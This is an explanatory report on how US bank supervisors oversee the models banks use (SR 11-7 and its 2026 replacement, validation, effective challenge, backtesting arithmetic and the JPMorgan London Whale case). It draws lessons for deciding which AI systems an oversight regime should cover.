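# Lessons for AI oversight from supervising every model a bank uses

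## What bank model supervision is and what it has to do with AI

Governments that want to oversee artificial intelligence have to decide whether to cover every AI system whose failure would matter or only the most powerful ones. Most laws on advanced AI cover only a few systems, selected by the computing power used to train them, what they can do, or the size of their developer. US bank supervisors took the broader approach with an older technology, mathematical models. Since 2011 they have expected banks, especially large ones, to list every model they use, test it, and have someone independent challenge it, with more effort for the models that matter more. This work is called model risk management.

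Recent arguments about AI have drawn on bank supervision. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can already use their tools on the AI inside banks. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes extending supervision to the companies that build the most advanced models. Neither proposal settles how wide the coverage should be, and a government could adopt bank-style supervision without requiring the list of every model that a bank keeps.

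### What banks use models for, and who gets hurt

Banks use models in most of their financial decisions. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It mentions models used for lending, valuing securities, measuring risk and calculating capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in the trade paper American Banker, adds fraud detection and stress testing, which estimates how a bank would fare in a severe recession.

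A bank's mistake with a model can harm people who have no stake in the bank. The simplest case is an applicant whom a credit model wrongly scores as a bad risk. US law gives such applicants some protection by requiring lenders to state their specific reasons for turning someone down. In 2022, the consumer regulator held that using an opaque algorithm does not excuse a lender from this requirement (O'Shaughnessy, 2023, *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*).

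A model that understates losses can do wider damage, because the bank may then hold too little capital and fail. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, describes how a failure spreads. The bank's creditors go unpaid, investors pull money out of similar banks, and forced sales push down the price of assets that other firms hold. If enough banks weaken at once, creditworthy households and businesses cannot borrow. The bank ignores these losses when it decides how much risk to take, because its shareholders do not bear them.

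The guidance on models has a narrower focus than this. In 2011 the agencies defined model risk in terms of financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to "adverse financial consequences." Neither definition mentions harm to an applicant who is scored wrongly. Anyone applying the method to AI would have to change the definition, because much of the feared harm would fall on outsiders.

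### The basic terms, with one loan model

Suppose a bank uses a formula to screen applications for car loans. The formula uses an applicant's income, debts and payment record to estimate the chance that the applicant will default within three years, say 4 percent. The bank lends if the estimate is below 5 percent.

The formula is a *model*, a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates for use in decisions. In 2026 the agencies added the word "complex" to the definition and excluded simple arithmetic and deterministic rules, so a line of code that rejects every applicant under 18 would not count as a model.

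*Model risk* is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or unsuited to its purpose. The car-loan model may be wrong because its data came from years when few people lost their jobs. Even if it is sound for car loans, it may do harm if the bank uses it for loans to small businesses.

*Validation* means checking that a model is soundly designed, performs as expected and stays within its limits. It includes *backtesting*, which means comparing past forecasts with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4 percent chance of default, about 40 should default. If 80 do, the validator has to find out whether the model lacks some important factor or whether there was a recession.

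*Effective challenge* is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A junior analyst who notices the 80 defaults does not provide effective challenge if the lending department can ignore the finding.

The *model inventory* is the bank's list of its models, with each one's purpose, owner, limits and test status. An entry marked "car loans only" gives a reviewer a chance to notice that the model is being used for small-business loans. *Materiality* is how much a model matters, which the agencies judge by its purpose and how much depends on its output. A model that decides on $3 billion of loans is material, and one that picks which customers receive a brochure probably is not. Banks can sort models by materiality and put more effort into the ones that matter more.

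### Supervision compared with enforcing a rule

Much regulation consists of a rule and a penalty for breaking it, but supervision starts before any violation. Wills reduces supervision to two elements: officials can obtain a firm's confidential information without first suspecting a violation, and they have discretion over how to respond to what they learn. A bank examiner can read internal risk assessments, interview staff and press the bank to change a practice that no rule forbids.

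Tolomia (2026), relaying a Reuters report, wrote that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine examination. Examiners ask how a bank uses it in lending, verifying customers and screening for sanctions, but according to that account the agencies had not required any particular practice. John Dugan, then head of the OCC, said that quantitative experts advise examiners on models but that the final judgment belongs to the examiner (OCC, 2006).

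Tarullo argues that banks get this treatment when most industries do not because regulators cannot measure the thing they want to limit. An environmental agency can measure the soot that leaves a chimney, but nobody can observe whether a bank is running a 1 percent risk of failure, so the rules use observable stand-ins such as minimum capital. A bank can satisfy the stand-in and still take on more risk than regulators intended, and one job of the supervisor is to look for that. The parallel with AI is fairly close, since training compute is also an observable stand-in for something that regulators cannot measure directly.

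Supervisors can also escalate. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes a similar arrangement for advanced AI, describes powers ranging from sending a letter to withdrawing a bank's license, with the milder ones used constantly and the most severe hardly ever. An important intermediate power is the "matter requiring attention," a formal notice that a bank must correct a problem.

That step has become harder to take. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains a rule that lets examiners from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issue such a notice only if a bank has broken a banking law or has departed from prudent practice in a way that has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. The rule took effect on November 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC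 finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). An incomplete inventory that posed no financial danger would probably not meet the new test. Most of the record on bank models therefore comes from a time when supervision was stricter.

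Wills concedes that supervisors with discretion can grow too close to the firms they watch, act arbitrarily, or leave firms unsure what compliance requires.

### How the guidance developed

The OCC issued examination guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and guidance on models in general in 2000. In Bulletin 2000-16, *Model Validation* (2000), it told national banks to have models reviewed by people independent of their builders, to compare results with actual outcomes and to keep a catalogue of models across the company. On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It also covered how banks build, use and govern models, and it called for a firm-wide inventory of all of them. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced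 the 21-page SR 11-7 with the 12-page SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as starting a payment. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following SR 26-2, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

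### Ways of choosing which AI systems to oversee

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A *compute threshold* is a rule that applies to models above a set amount of training compute. Such a rule is attractive because a developer can calculate the number, at least roughly, before training begins. Its weakness is that it rests on the assumption that capability comes mainly from ever larger runs of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that nearly every major regulation then in force or in draft relied on this assumption, and that recent events had undermined it.

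A *capability threshold* applies instead to models that can do specified dangerous things, such as give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models as highly capable ones that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety." This threshold matches regulators' concerns more closely than a count of operations does. But somebody has to test a model to learn whether the rule covers it, and the paper warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.

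*Consequence-based scope* depends on what would happen if a system failed or was misused, not on its size or sophistication. The OCC (2026) used this approach in November, in a framework for examiners on "super intelligence," the US government's new term for AI. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

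The car-loan model shows how much these approaches differ. It would fall below any plausible compute threshold and has no dangerous capabilities, yet thousands of people's credit depends on it. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is harder to judge by its consequences, because that requires knowing what the model is for, and its developer cannot list all the uses that customers will find for it.

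Bank guidance only partly follows the consequence-based approach, because a bank first decides whether something is a model and only then considers how much it matters. SR 26-2 would exclude the OCC's payment agent at the first step, both because it follows fixed rules and because it is an agent.

### Which institutions, and which models inside them

Arguments about scope often confuse which institutions a regime covers with which of their models it covers, though the answers can be quite different. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to SR 11-7, applied to all the banking organizations the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) want AI statutes to cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A Lawfare article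 on self-regulation for the AI industry contrasts the European Union AI Act's compute threshold for models with financial triggers for firms.

| Regime or proposal | Which institutions | Which models inside them |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011) | All supervised banks, in proportion to size and model use | All quantitative models |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Complex quantitative models, without generative or agentic AI |
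| EU AI Act's compute floor | Any developer with a model above the floor | Models above the floor |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | Large AI developers | No selection by model |
| Wills's proposal | Developers that train a model above a compute threshold | Whatever supervisors decide to ask about |

Bank supervisors have tried to reach every model, but only inside institutions that banking law already covered. A finance company outside any banking group can run the same car-loan model as a bank without owing bank supervisors an inventory. A compute threshold for AI can also allow broad coverage of the developers it selects. In Wills's scheme, the threshold decides which developers are supervised, and the supervisor can then examine all of a developer's work, including unreleased models. This is close to the bank arrangement. Oversight of every consequential AI system wherever it is used,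 in hospitals and hiring departments as well as laboratories, would be broad in both the institutions and the systems it covers, and bank supervision has never tested that.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Supervisory texts are the best source for what officials wanted from banks. They are weak evidence of what banks did, and even weaker evidence of whether it helped, because this kind of guidance is not binding by itself.

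Official reports on failures and large losses show more of what happens in practice. Investigators often trace in detail how a bad model got past the people who should have stopped it. But they write after something has gone wrong, so near misses and errors that validators catch in time rarely lead to a public report. In 2000 the OCC reported several cases in which relying on a model had serious consequences, and "many more" in which banks escaped large losses "only fortuitously." Hindsight is also a problem. Tarullo points out that the purpose of supervision is so general that people can blame almost any bank failure at least partly on supervision, and he cautions against reading too much into case studies, including his own.

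Statistical studies can cover many banks and many forecasts, including successful ones, but they need outcomes to compare with the forecasts. A bank can check value at risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days, against each day's trading, while a model of 30-year mortgages takes far longer to check. Borrowers also tend to default together in recessions, so 10,000 loans from one downturn contain less information than 10,000 independent loans would. The larger problem is that nobody can tell whether supervision made models more or less accurate unless they know how similar models perform without it.

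Attempts to build model inventories, in banks and elsewhere, can show whether an institution can find the models it uses and how much work that takes. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether an inventory is complete because they seldom have a better list to check it against. Even if an inventory is complete, the models on it could be bad.

Bank supervisors' decisions about generative AI are also informative, because these officials know the method's limits from long use. However, their reasons may mix technical judgment with the policy of the administration they serve, and decisions from 2026 have had little time to produce results. Experience with thresholds in AI law can show which models a threshold covers and how quickly it goes out of date. It cannot yet show much about whether these laws prevent disasters, because the disasters they target are rare or have never happened, and a few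 years without one would be expected with or without the law.

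## What a bank is expected to do with each model

SR 11-7, guidance from US supervisors, sets out in detail what a bank should do with a model from the first proposal onward. Banks worked with it for fifteen years, so it is a better guide to the method than its looser 2026 replacement. The car-loan model introduced earlier can illustrate the steps in the guidance, but the bank and its figures are invented.

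### One model from proposal to retirement

Work on a model begins with a written statement of its purpose. The car-lending department wants a model to decide which applicants get a loan, and the department becomes the model's owner, responsible for its use and performance. The model enters the inventory while developers are still building it, because the Federal Reserve and OCC asked in 2011 for a list of models in development, in use and recently retired. The entry records the model's purpose and limits, the sources of its inputs and any other models that feed it. It also lists the people responsible for building and validating the model, the dates of past and planned validations, and an estimate of how long the model will stay valid. If the bank later builds a used-car version that needs its own validation, that version gets its own entry.

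Next the bank decides how material the model is. Neither text prescribes a set of tiers, so each bank sets its own. The car-loan model belongs in the top tier, and the model that picks who receives a brochure would go in the bottom one. The Federal Reserve accepted in 2026 that a bank need only identify an immaterial model like this, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material. A bank with many models therefore doesn't have to fully validate each one.

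The developers then choose a method, explain why they prefer it to the alternatives, and show that the borrowers in their data resemble the people who will apply. They test the formula on loans they held back while fitting it and on loans from other years. They also feed it extreme values to see where it stops giving sensible answers. The tests have to suit what the model will be used for. A model can rank applicants perfectly from safest to riskiest and still estimate every applicant's chance of default at half the true figure. A bank that used such a model to reject applicants above a 5 percent chance of default would lend to people whose true chance was 9 percent.

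Next, the bank has the model validated, normally by people who did not build it, will not use it and have no stake in the result. They first assess its *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether the design makes sense, research supports the choice of variables, and the data fit the purpose. They might object, for example, that the developers used only loans from years of low unemployment. They also change the inputs slightly to see how the output responds. If adding $500 to an applicant's income moves the estimate from 4 percent to 9 percent, the model is unstable.

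*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's estimates with what borrowers did. In the earlier example, the bank expected about 40 defaults among 1,000 borrowers and saw 80. If the model were accurate and borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the number of defaults would fall between 28 and 52 about 95 percent of the time, so 80 would be strong evidence against the model. But a recession could also explain the extra defaults, so the validator cannot tell from this calculation alone whether the model is wrong.

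This comparison is also slow, since a three-year forecast takes three years to check. The agencies added early-warning measures but did not let them replace the full backtest. For example, a bank might track the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first six months. These measures don't help with applicants the model turned down, because the bank never lends to them and so never learns which would have repaid.

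*Monitoring* starts when the model goes into use. Staff check that the incoming data are still accurate, that nobody has changed the code without permission, and that the estimates stay reasonably close to a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's data. They also record overrides, cases where a loan officer ignores the model. If overrides are frequent, or consistently do better than the model's answers, the model probably needs rebuilding.

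Validators can approve a model with limits. They might allow the car-loan model only for loans up to $40,000 and applicants with at least two years of credit history, because the bank has little data outside those limits. The bank should not use a model with significant defects, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until developers fix the defects. Risk-control staff need the authority to enforce these limits. They may sometimes allow a model to be used before validation is complete, but only temporarily and with other controls in place.

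The bank should validate the model again when it makes a material change or puts the model to a new use, such as lending to small businesses. After a change, the bank tests the old and new versions against the same outcomes, and if the new one does no better, the developers have more work to do. A quicker fix is to add a margin of safety, such as by raising every estimate by a fifth. The agencies accepted such margins but warned that banks can use them as an excuse not to improve the model, and that an adjustment that looks cautious may not be.

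Neither text describes how to retire a model. Under SR 11-7, a retired model stays on the inventory for a while, which is useful because loans approved using it may have years left to run. Internal auditors examine the whole process without repeating the validation. They check whether reviews happened on time, whether staff kept to the limits, and whether the inventory is complete.

### The three conditions of effective challenge

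A bank could complete all of these steps on paper without changing anything. The agencies' protection against this is effective challenge, which they said in 2011 depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Challengers have the right incentives if they lose nothing by finding a fault. Separating them from the developers and paying them for the quality of their reviews helps. Competence means technical skill and familiarity with the business, since a statistician who knows nothing about car lending may miss that dealers steer weak applicants to particular lenders. Influence comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers. The agencies suggested looking for evidence of influence in records of models the bank changed because of validation. Outsiders can use this test too, because if validation has never led to a change, either the models are remarkably good or the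 validators have no influence.

The people who use a model cannot replace the challengers. The Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out that users seldom question a result that favors them. For example, sales staff who earn commission on car loans will protest if the model rejects too many applicants, but not if it approves too many.

The 2026 text lists the conditions as expertise, independence and organizational standing. Most of the substance survives, but the advice on pay is gone.

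This approach appeals to regulators partly because they do not need to fully understand how a complex model works, as O'Shaughnessy observed. They can instead ask who reviewed it and what happened to the findings. The weakness is that a bank with a respectable review process can still have a bad model.

### Purchased models and shared errors

Many banks buy models instead of building them. If the car-loan model came from a vendor, the bank might never see its code, which the vendor may treat as a trade secret. Under SR 11-7, the bank was still supposed to validate the model, starting with evidence from the vendor about how it was built and tested, what data went into it and where it might fail. The bank was then expected to check its own use of the model, relying more on varying the inputs and on comparisons with other models, and to track the results with its own borrowers. It was also expected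 to have a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model or went out of business.

The 2026 text keeps the principle that a bank should validate what it buys, but drops the contingency plan. CRA, a consulting firm that sells help with vendor models, says in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that the new wording sets a higher standard. That seems doubtful, because the older text already called for nearly everything the new one does, and in more detail. CRA is more persuasive in arguing that a small bank has little leverage over a major model provider, and it suggests that banks could pool their efforts and share validation standards.

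Checking models one at a time can also miss errors that they share. Suppose the bank's models for car loans, credit cards and capital all rely on the same unemployment forecast. Each could pass its own validation, but all three would fail together if the forecast was wrong. Both texts tell banks to consider this aggregate risk, which arises from common data, assumptions or methods and from models that feed one another. An inventory that records each model's inputs shows the overlap, which is one of the better reasons to list models that look unimportant individually. Neither text offers a way to calculate the combined risk. Both also cover only risk within a single bank, so a vendor's error that affected fifty banks would appear in fifty separate inventories.

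### What changed in 2026

SR 26-2 keeps the main parts of the method and removes much of the detail and most of the firm expectations.

| Point | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no theory behind them are out |
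| Inventory | Banks should keep a firm-wide inventory of all models | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year for each model, with full validation at some fixed interval | Depends on the model and on practical constraints |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | Rigor matters more than organizational structure |
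| Which banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Ignoring the guidance | No statement about consequences | Brings no supervisory criticism |

The new definition matters most for spreadsheets. In 2011 the agencies singled out spreadsheets and other tools that users build for themselves as "particularly prone to model risk." The 2026 definition excludes simple arithmetic, so some of these tools no longer count as models. A statistical model that runs in a spreadsheet should still count, like the value-at-risk model that failed at JPMorgan in 2012. But someone has to decide whether a given spreadsheet is simple, and a bank that does not list its spreadsheets may never make that decision. CRA thinks the definition may also exclude some machine-learning methods, such as k-means clustering, which sorts customers into groups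 by similarity.

The agencies no longer say that banks should keep an inventory of their models, but they still imply that a bank should know what models it has. Although they dropped the list of contents and the mention of retired models, they still describe what an effective inventory includes. They also say that a bank may treat a model as immaterial and simply monitor it, which requires the bank to identify the model first.

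Banks had complained about the frequency of review, partly because the guidance had been misread. SR 11-7 called for an annual review, which could simply confirm earlier work, and a full validation at "some fixed interval." The OCC acknowledged in October 2025 that the interval "has sometimes been understood as annual" and that even small, simple banks had conducted full validations every year. It told community banks, those with up to $30 billion in assets, that they did not have to validate annually. Six months later the agencies removed the annual review for all banks. That seems to be more than the complaint called for, since they could have kept a brief yearly check and made clear that it was not a full validation.

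The agencies' 2026 text on independence moves toward a view they had already expressed in 2011, when they wrote that independence was "not an end in itself" and that developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. The 2026 text no longer says that validators should generally have no stake in the result. But it keeps "sufficient independence" as part of effective challenge, so a bank that let developers approve their own models would have trouble claiming to follow it.

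The $30 billion figure is a guide. A smaller bank may fall within the guidance if it relies heavily on complex models or does unusual business, and a larger one can adapt the practices to its risks. The agencies describe the guidance's scope slightly differently. The OCC says the guidance applies to all community banks, subject to its limitations, while the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that it generally does not apply to the models of banks at or below the figure unless those banks have significant exposure to model risk.

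The OCC withdrew other documents at the same time, including its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and the model risk booklet in its handbook for examiners. As a result, much less official text now covers the car-loan model.

### How much legal force the guidance has

SR 11-7 was never binding on banks, but its legal status was in dispute because what a regulator calls guidance can still change how firms behave. In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, whether SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to submit each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and the Federal Reserve had not submitted SR 11-7.

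GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019) that the letter was a rule under the Act. The Act defines a rule broadly as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, and SR 11-7 met each part of that definition. The Act exempts agency procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders, but GAO found that the guidance could lead banks to change their internal operations and so had a substantial effect. The Federal Reserve replied that such letters are not binding. GAO answered that this made no difference because Congress had meant the Act to cover guidance documents as well.

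The opinion allowed Congress to vote on overturning SR 11-7, but it did not cancel the guidance or make it enforceable against banks. Brannon and Carey (2024) explain in *The Congressional Review Act* that Congress treats the publication of such an opinion in its official record as if the agency had submitted the rule, so members can use the Act's procedures to overturn it. Congress first overturned an agency action this way in 2018. SR 11-7 remained in place until the agencies replaced it themselves.

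Regulators were meanwhile limiting how they could use any guidance. In 2018, five agencies declared that examiners would not criticize a bank for "violating" guidance. The Federal Reserve made this a regulation in *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) and explicitly extended it to matters requiring attention. The current text, *Use of supervisory guidance* in the eCFR, binds the Federal Reserve Board. The promise in SR 26-2 not to criticize banks for non-compliance therefore mostly repeats a rule that already applied to SR 11-7.

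In practice, examiners long treated the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk in *Key changes under the federal banking agencies' revised model risk management guidance* (2026). Davis Polk advises banks and sees the matter from their side, but its claim is consistent with the OCC's own account of small banks performing unnecessary annual validations. If this is right, the guidance's influence came largely from examiners' discretion, and a government that copied the text for AI without comparable examiners should expect it to have less influence.

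The 2026 promise also has limits. In its summary, the FDIC wrote more carefully that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The agencies can still act against unsafe practices, but how much they can do depends on what counts as unsafe, and they have changed their minds about how early to step in. In the 2021 rulemaking, bank trade groups asked them to limit matters requiring attention to violations of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. The agencies refused, saying that catching deficient practices early served both the public and the banks. The rule that the OCC and the FDIC adopted in August 2026, described earlier, is much closer to what the trade groups had requested.

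Opponents of the 2026 rule argued that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, that the commenters had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match supervisory experience. The dispute matters for models because model risk management consists largely of policies, procedures and documentation. An examiner who finds a poor model inventory can still make what the OCC calls a supervisory observation, but the bank's management need not act on it or show it to the board.

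### What a year of backtesting can show

Rules for trading models have had more force, because a bank may have to hold more capital if its model does poorly on a backtest, which compares the model's forecasts with what happened. The test dates from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, writes standards that national regulators adopt. Trading models are about as easy to check against reality as any in banking, because they make a forecast every trading day and the outcome is known the next.

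Each day the bank estimates a value at risk that its trading losses should exceed on only 1 day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For no exceptions this gives 8.1 percent, and for one to four it gives 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 percent. These add up to 89.2 percent. An accurate model will therefore have five or more exceptions in 10.8 percent of years, about one year in nine. It will have ten or more in only 0.025 percent, or one year in 4,000.

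The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the results into green, amber and red zones. The next table shows how often a model would fall in each zone if its true rate of exceptions were the intended 1 percent, or 2 or 3 percent.

| Exceptions in 250 days | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 (green) | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 (amber) | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
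| 10 or more (red) | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model with a true exception rate of 2 percent understates how often large losses occur by half, yet it gets a green result, meaning four or fewer exceptions, in 43.9 percent of years. If a supervisor initially thinks a bank's model is equally likely to have a true rate of 1 percent or 2 percent, a green result lowers the chance that the rate is 2 percent only from one half to one third.

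Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If supervisors rejected every model with even one exception, they would reject 91.9 percent of accurate models. If they waited for seven exceptions, they would reject only 1.4 percent of accurate models but would accept a model with a 3 percent exception rate 37.5 percent of the time. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives this as the reason for having three zones. A result in the amber zone is inconclusive, so the supervisor should invite the bank to provide more information before acting.

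The bank's capital requirement for trading risk includes a multiplier that rises with the number of exceptions. It is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five exceptions and 2.00 at ten or more. The increase is meant to bring the bank's capital back to where an accurate model would have put it. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2 percent. If trading results followed a normal distribution, the loss exceeded 1 percent of the time would be about 1.13 times the loss exceeded 2 percent of the time. Multiplying 1.50 by 1.13 gives about 1.70. The Basel Committee concedes that a larger increase may be needed in real markets, because extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically or may forbid use of the model.

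More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a cut-off of 15 exceptions would reject an accurate model about 8 percent of the time and miss a model with exceptions on 2 percent of days about 10 percent of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and both the market and the model are likely to change in that time. The calculation also assumes that each day's result is independent of the last. Bad days often come in runs, so in 2011 the agencies told banks to check whether exceptions cluster as well as how many there are.

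### Failures too rare to count

Many of the failures that worry supervisors happen far less often than 1 day in 100, and the usual evidence against them is that they have not happened yet. A short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose each trial has a chance p of failure, and n independent trials pass without one. The chance of that clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving gives

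p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any failure rate above 3/n would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, so 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound. A hundred trials without a failure leave open a failure rate of up to 3 percent, and a thousand leave open 0.3 percent. To bring the bound down to one in a million takes about 3 million trials.

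A year without exceptions does not establish that a trading model meets its 1 percent standard. With no exceptions in 250 days, the upper bound on the exception rate is 1.2 percent at 95 percent confidence. If each year counts as one trial, a bank would need 299 years without a failure to show, at the same level of confidence, that its annual risk of failure was below 1 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI systems. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no dangerous behavior, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system handling a million requests a day would behave dangerously 300 times daily. This bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. A developer learns much less from 10,000 slight variations on one question than from 10,000 different questions.

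When a bank lacked the data for a proper backtest, SR 11-7 offered no statistical substitute. The bank was expected to pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, and to make sure that senior managers who relied on the model knew what the bank had been unable to test.

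## Reports on model failures inside supervised banks

Even when failures are too rare to count, investigators can study them one at a time. Three US banks have had failures public enough to study this way: JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank. In each case it helps to know whether the bank had the model on its list, whether anyone validated it, who objected and whether they could stop it, what supervisors knew, and whether the model would meet the 2026 definition. The answers are more complete for JPMorgan because investigators published far more about it than about the other two.

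### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for lending. One of them took such large positions that he became known as the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the fullest account. Subcommittee staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and reviewed more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. The report also draws on one that the bank's task force published in January 2013.

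In late 2011 senior managers told the investment office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a risk-adjusted measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The traders estimated that selling positions would cost between $400 million and $516 million, according to a letter from Senator Carl Levin to bank regulators (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013). In December Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, proposed cutting risk-weighted assets by $13 billion. He expected $7 billion of that to come from changing models and only $2 billion from reducing the portfolio.

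One of the models was for value at risk. The bank's existing version estimated a one-day loss that the office should exceed on only 5 days in 100. An OCC examiner told the subcommittee that the bank calculated it by averaging the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. If results follow a normal distribution, this average almost exactly equals the loss exceeded 5 percent of the time, because the average of the worst eighth of days is about 1.65 standard deviations below the mean.

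Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, designed the replacement. He had never built a value-at-risk model, and he told the subcommittee that he felt rushed during the two months it took. He and the traders thought, with some reason, that the old model overstated the risk. By Hagan's account, losses had not exceeded the old model's figure once in the previous year. With an accurate model, losses would have exceeded the figure on 12 or 13 days out of 250, and if the days were independent the chance of this never happening would be 0.95^250, or about 1 in 370,000. The old model was therefore almost certainly too cautious for that year's conditions. But this did not show that the new model was accurate, and results from a quiet year are a poor guide to a portfolio's risk after it triples in size.

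On January 16, 2012, the office's trades pushed it over its own limit of $95 million and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank stayed over its limit for four days. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer, John Hogan, then approved a temporary increase to $140 million. The email asking for their approval predicted that the new model would soon lower the office's figure by 44 percent. Dimon told the subcommittee that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds."

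The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model on January 30. For January 27, the first day the new model covered, it gave a value at risk of $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old model. By April 6 the two figures were $68 million and $192 million. The bank considered lowering the office's limit to $70 million to match the new model but left it at $95 million. By the end of March the traders had increased the face value of the portfolio's contracts from $51 billion to $157 billion. Under the old model they would have been over their limit almost the whole time.

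Part of the fall in measured risk came from a spreadsheet error. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) drew attention to the task force's account of it, which appeared in an appendix. Hagan meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so every change came out at half its proper size. In a passage quoted by the New Statesman, the task force concluded that the error probably halved measured volatility and so lowered the value at risk.

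Campbell (2016), in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines*, reasonably blames this formula for a significant understatement of the risk, but the formula may account for only part of the 50 percent drop. The new model also used a different method, contained other calculation errors and relied on a component that no reviewer had tested.

The validators reviewed this model, described its spreadsheet process as "error prone," and asked the office to automate it. They set no deadline, and the office never automated it. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time the reviewers did only limited backtesting because the office lacked the data for more. The subcommittee found no sign that any reviewer asked why measured risk had fallen so far.

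The reviewers had the formal power to refuse approval, but they were under pressure to grant it. Martin-Artajo forwarded one email to Hagan and advised him to "keep the pressure on our friends" in model validation, and the task force found some evidence that the pressure had worked. According to the trade magazine CFO, the task force also found that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the investment office.

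According to Levin's letter, OCC examiners later found that JPMorgan was using 40 value-at-risk models that its own validators had disapproved. Another model for the investment office had run for several years without approval because its developers had not supplied the necessary documents, and the validators had never told senior management. The OCC concluded that the validators lacked "stature" and could not provide effective challenge. It added that regulatory guidance "required" such challenge, although the guidance was not binding. This wording is consistent with Davis Polk's claim that examiners treated SR 11-7 as law.

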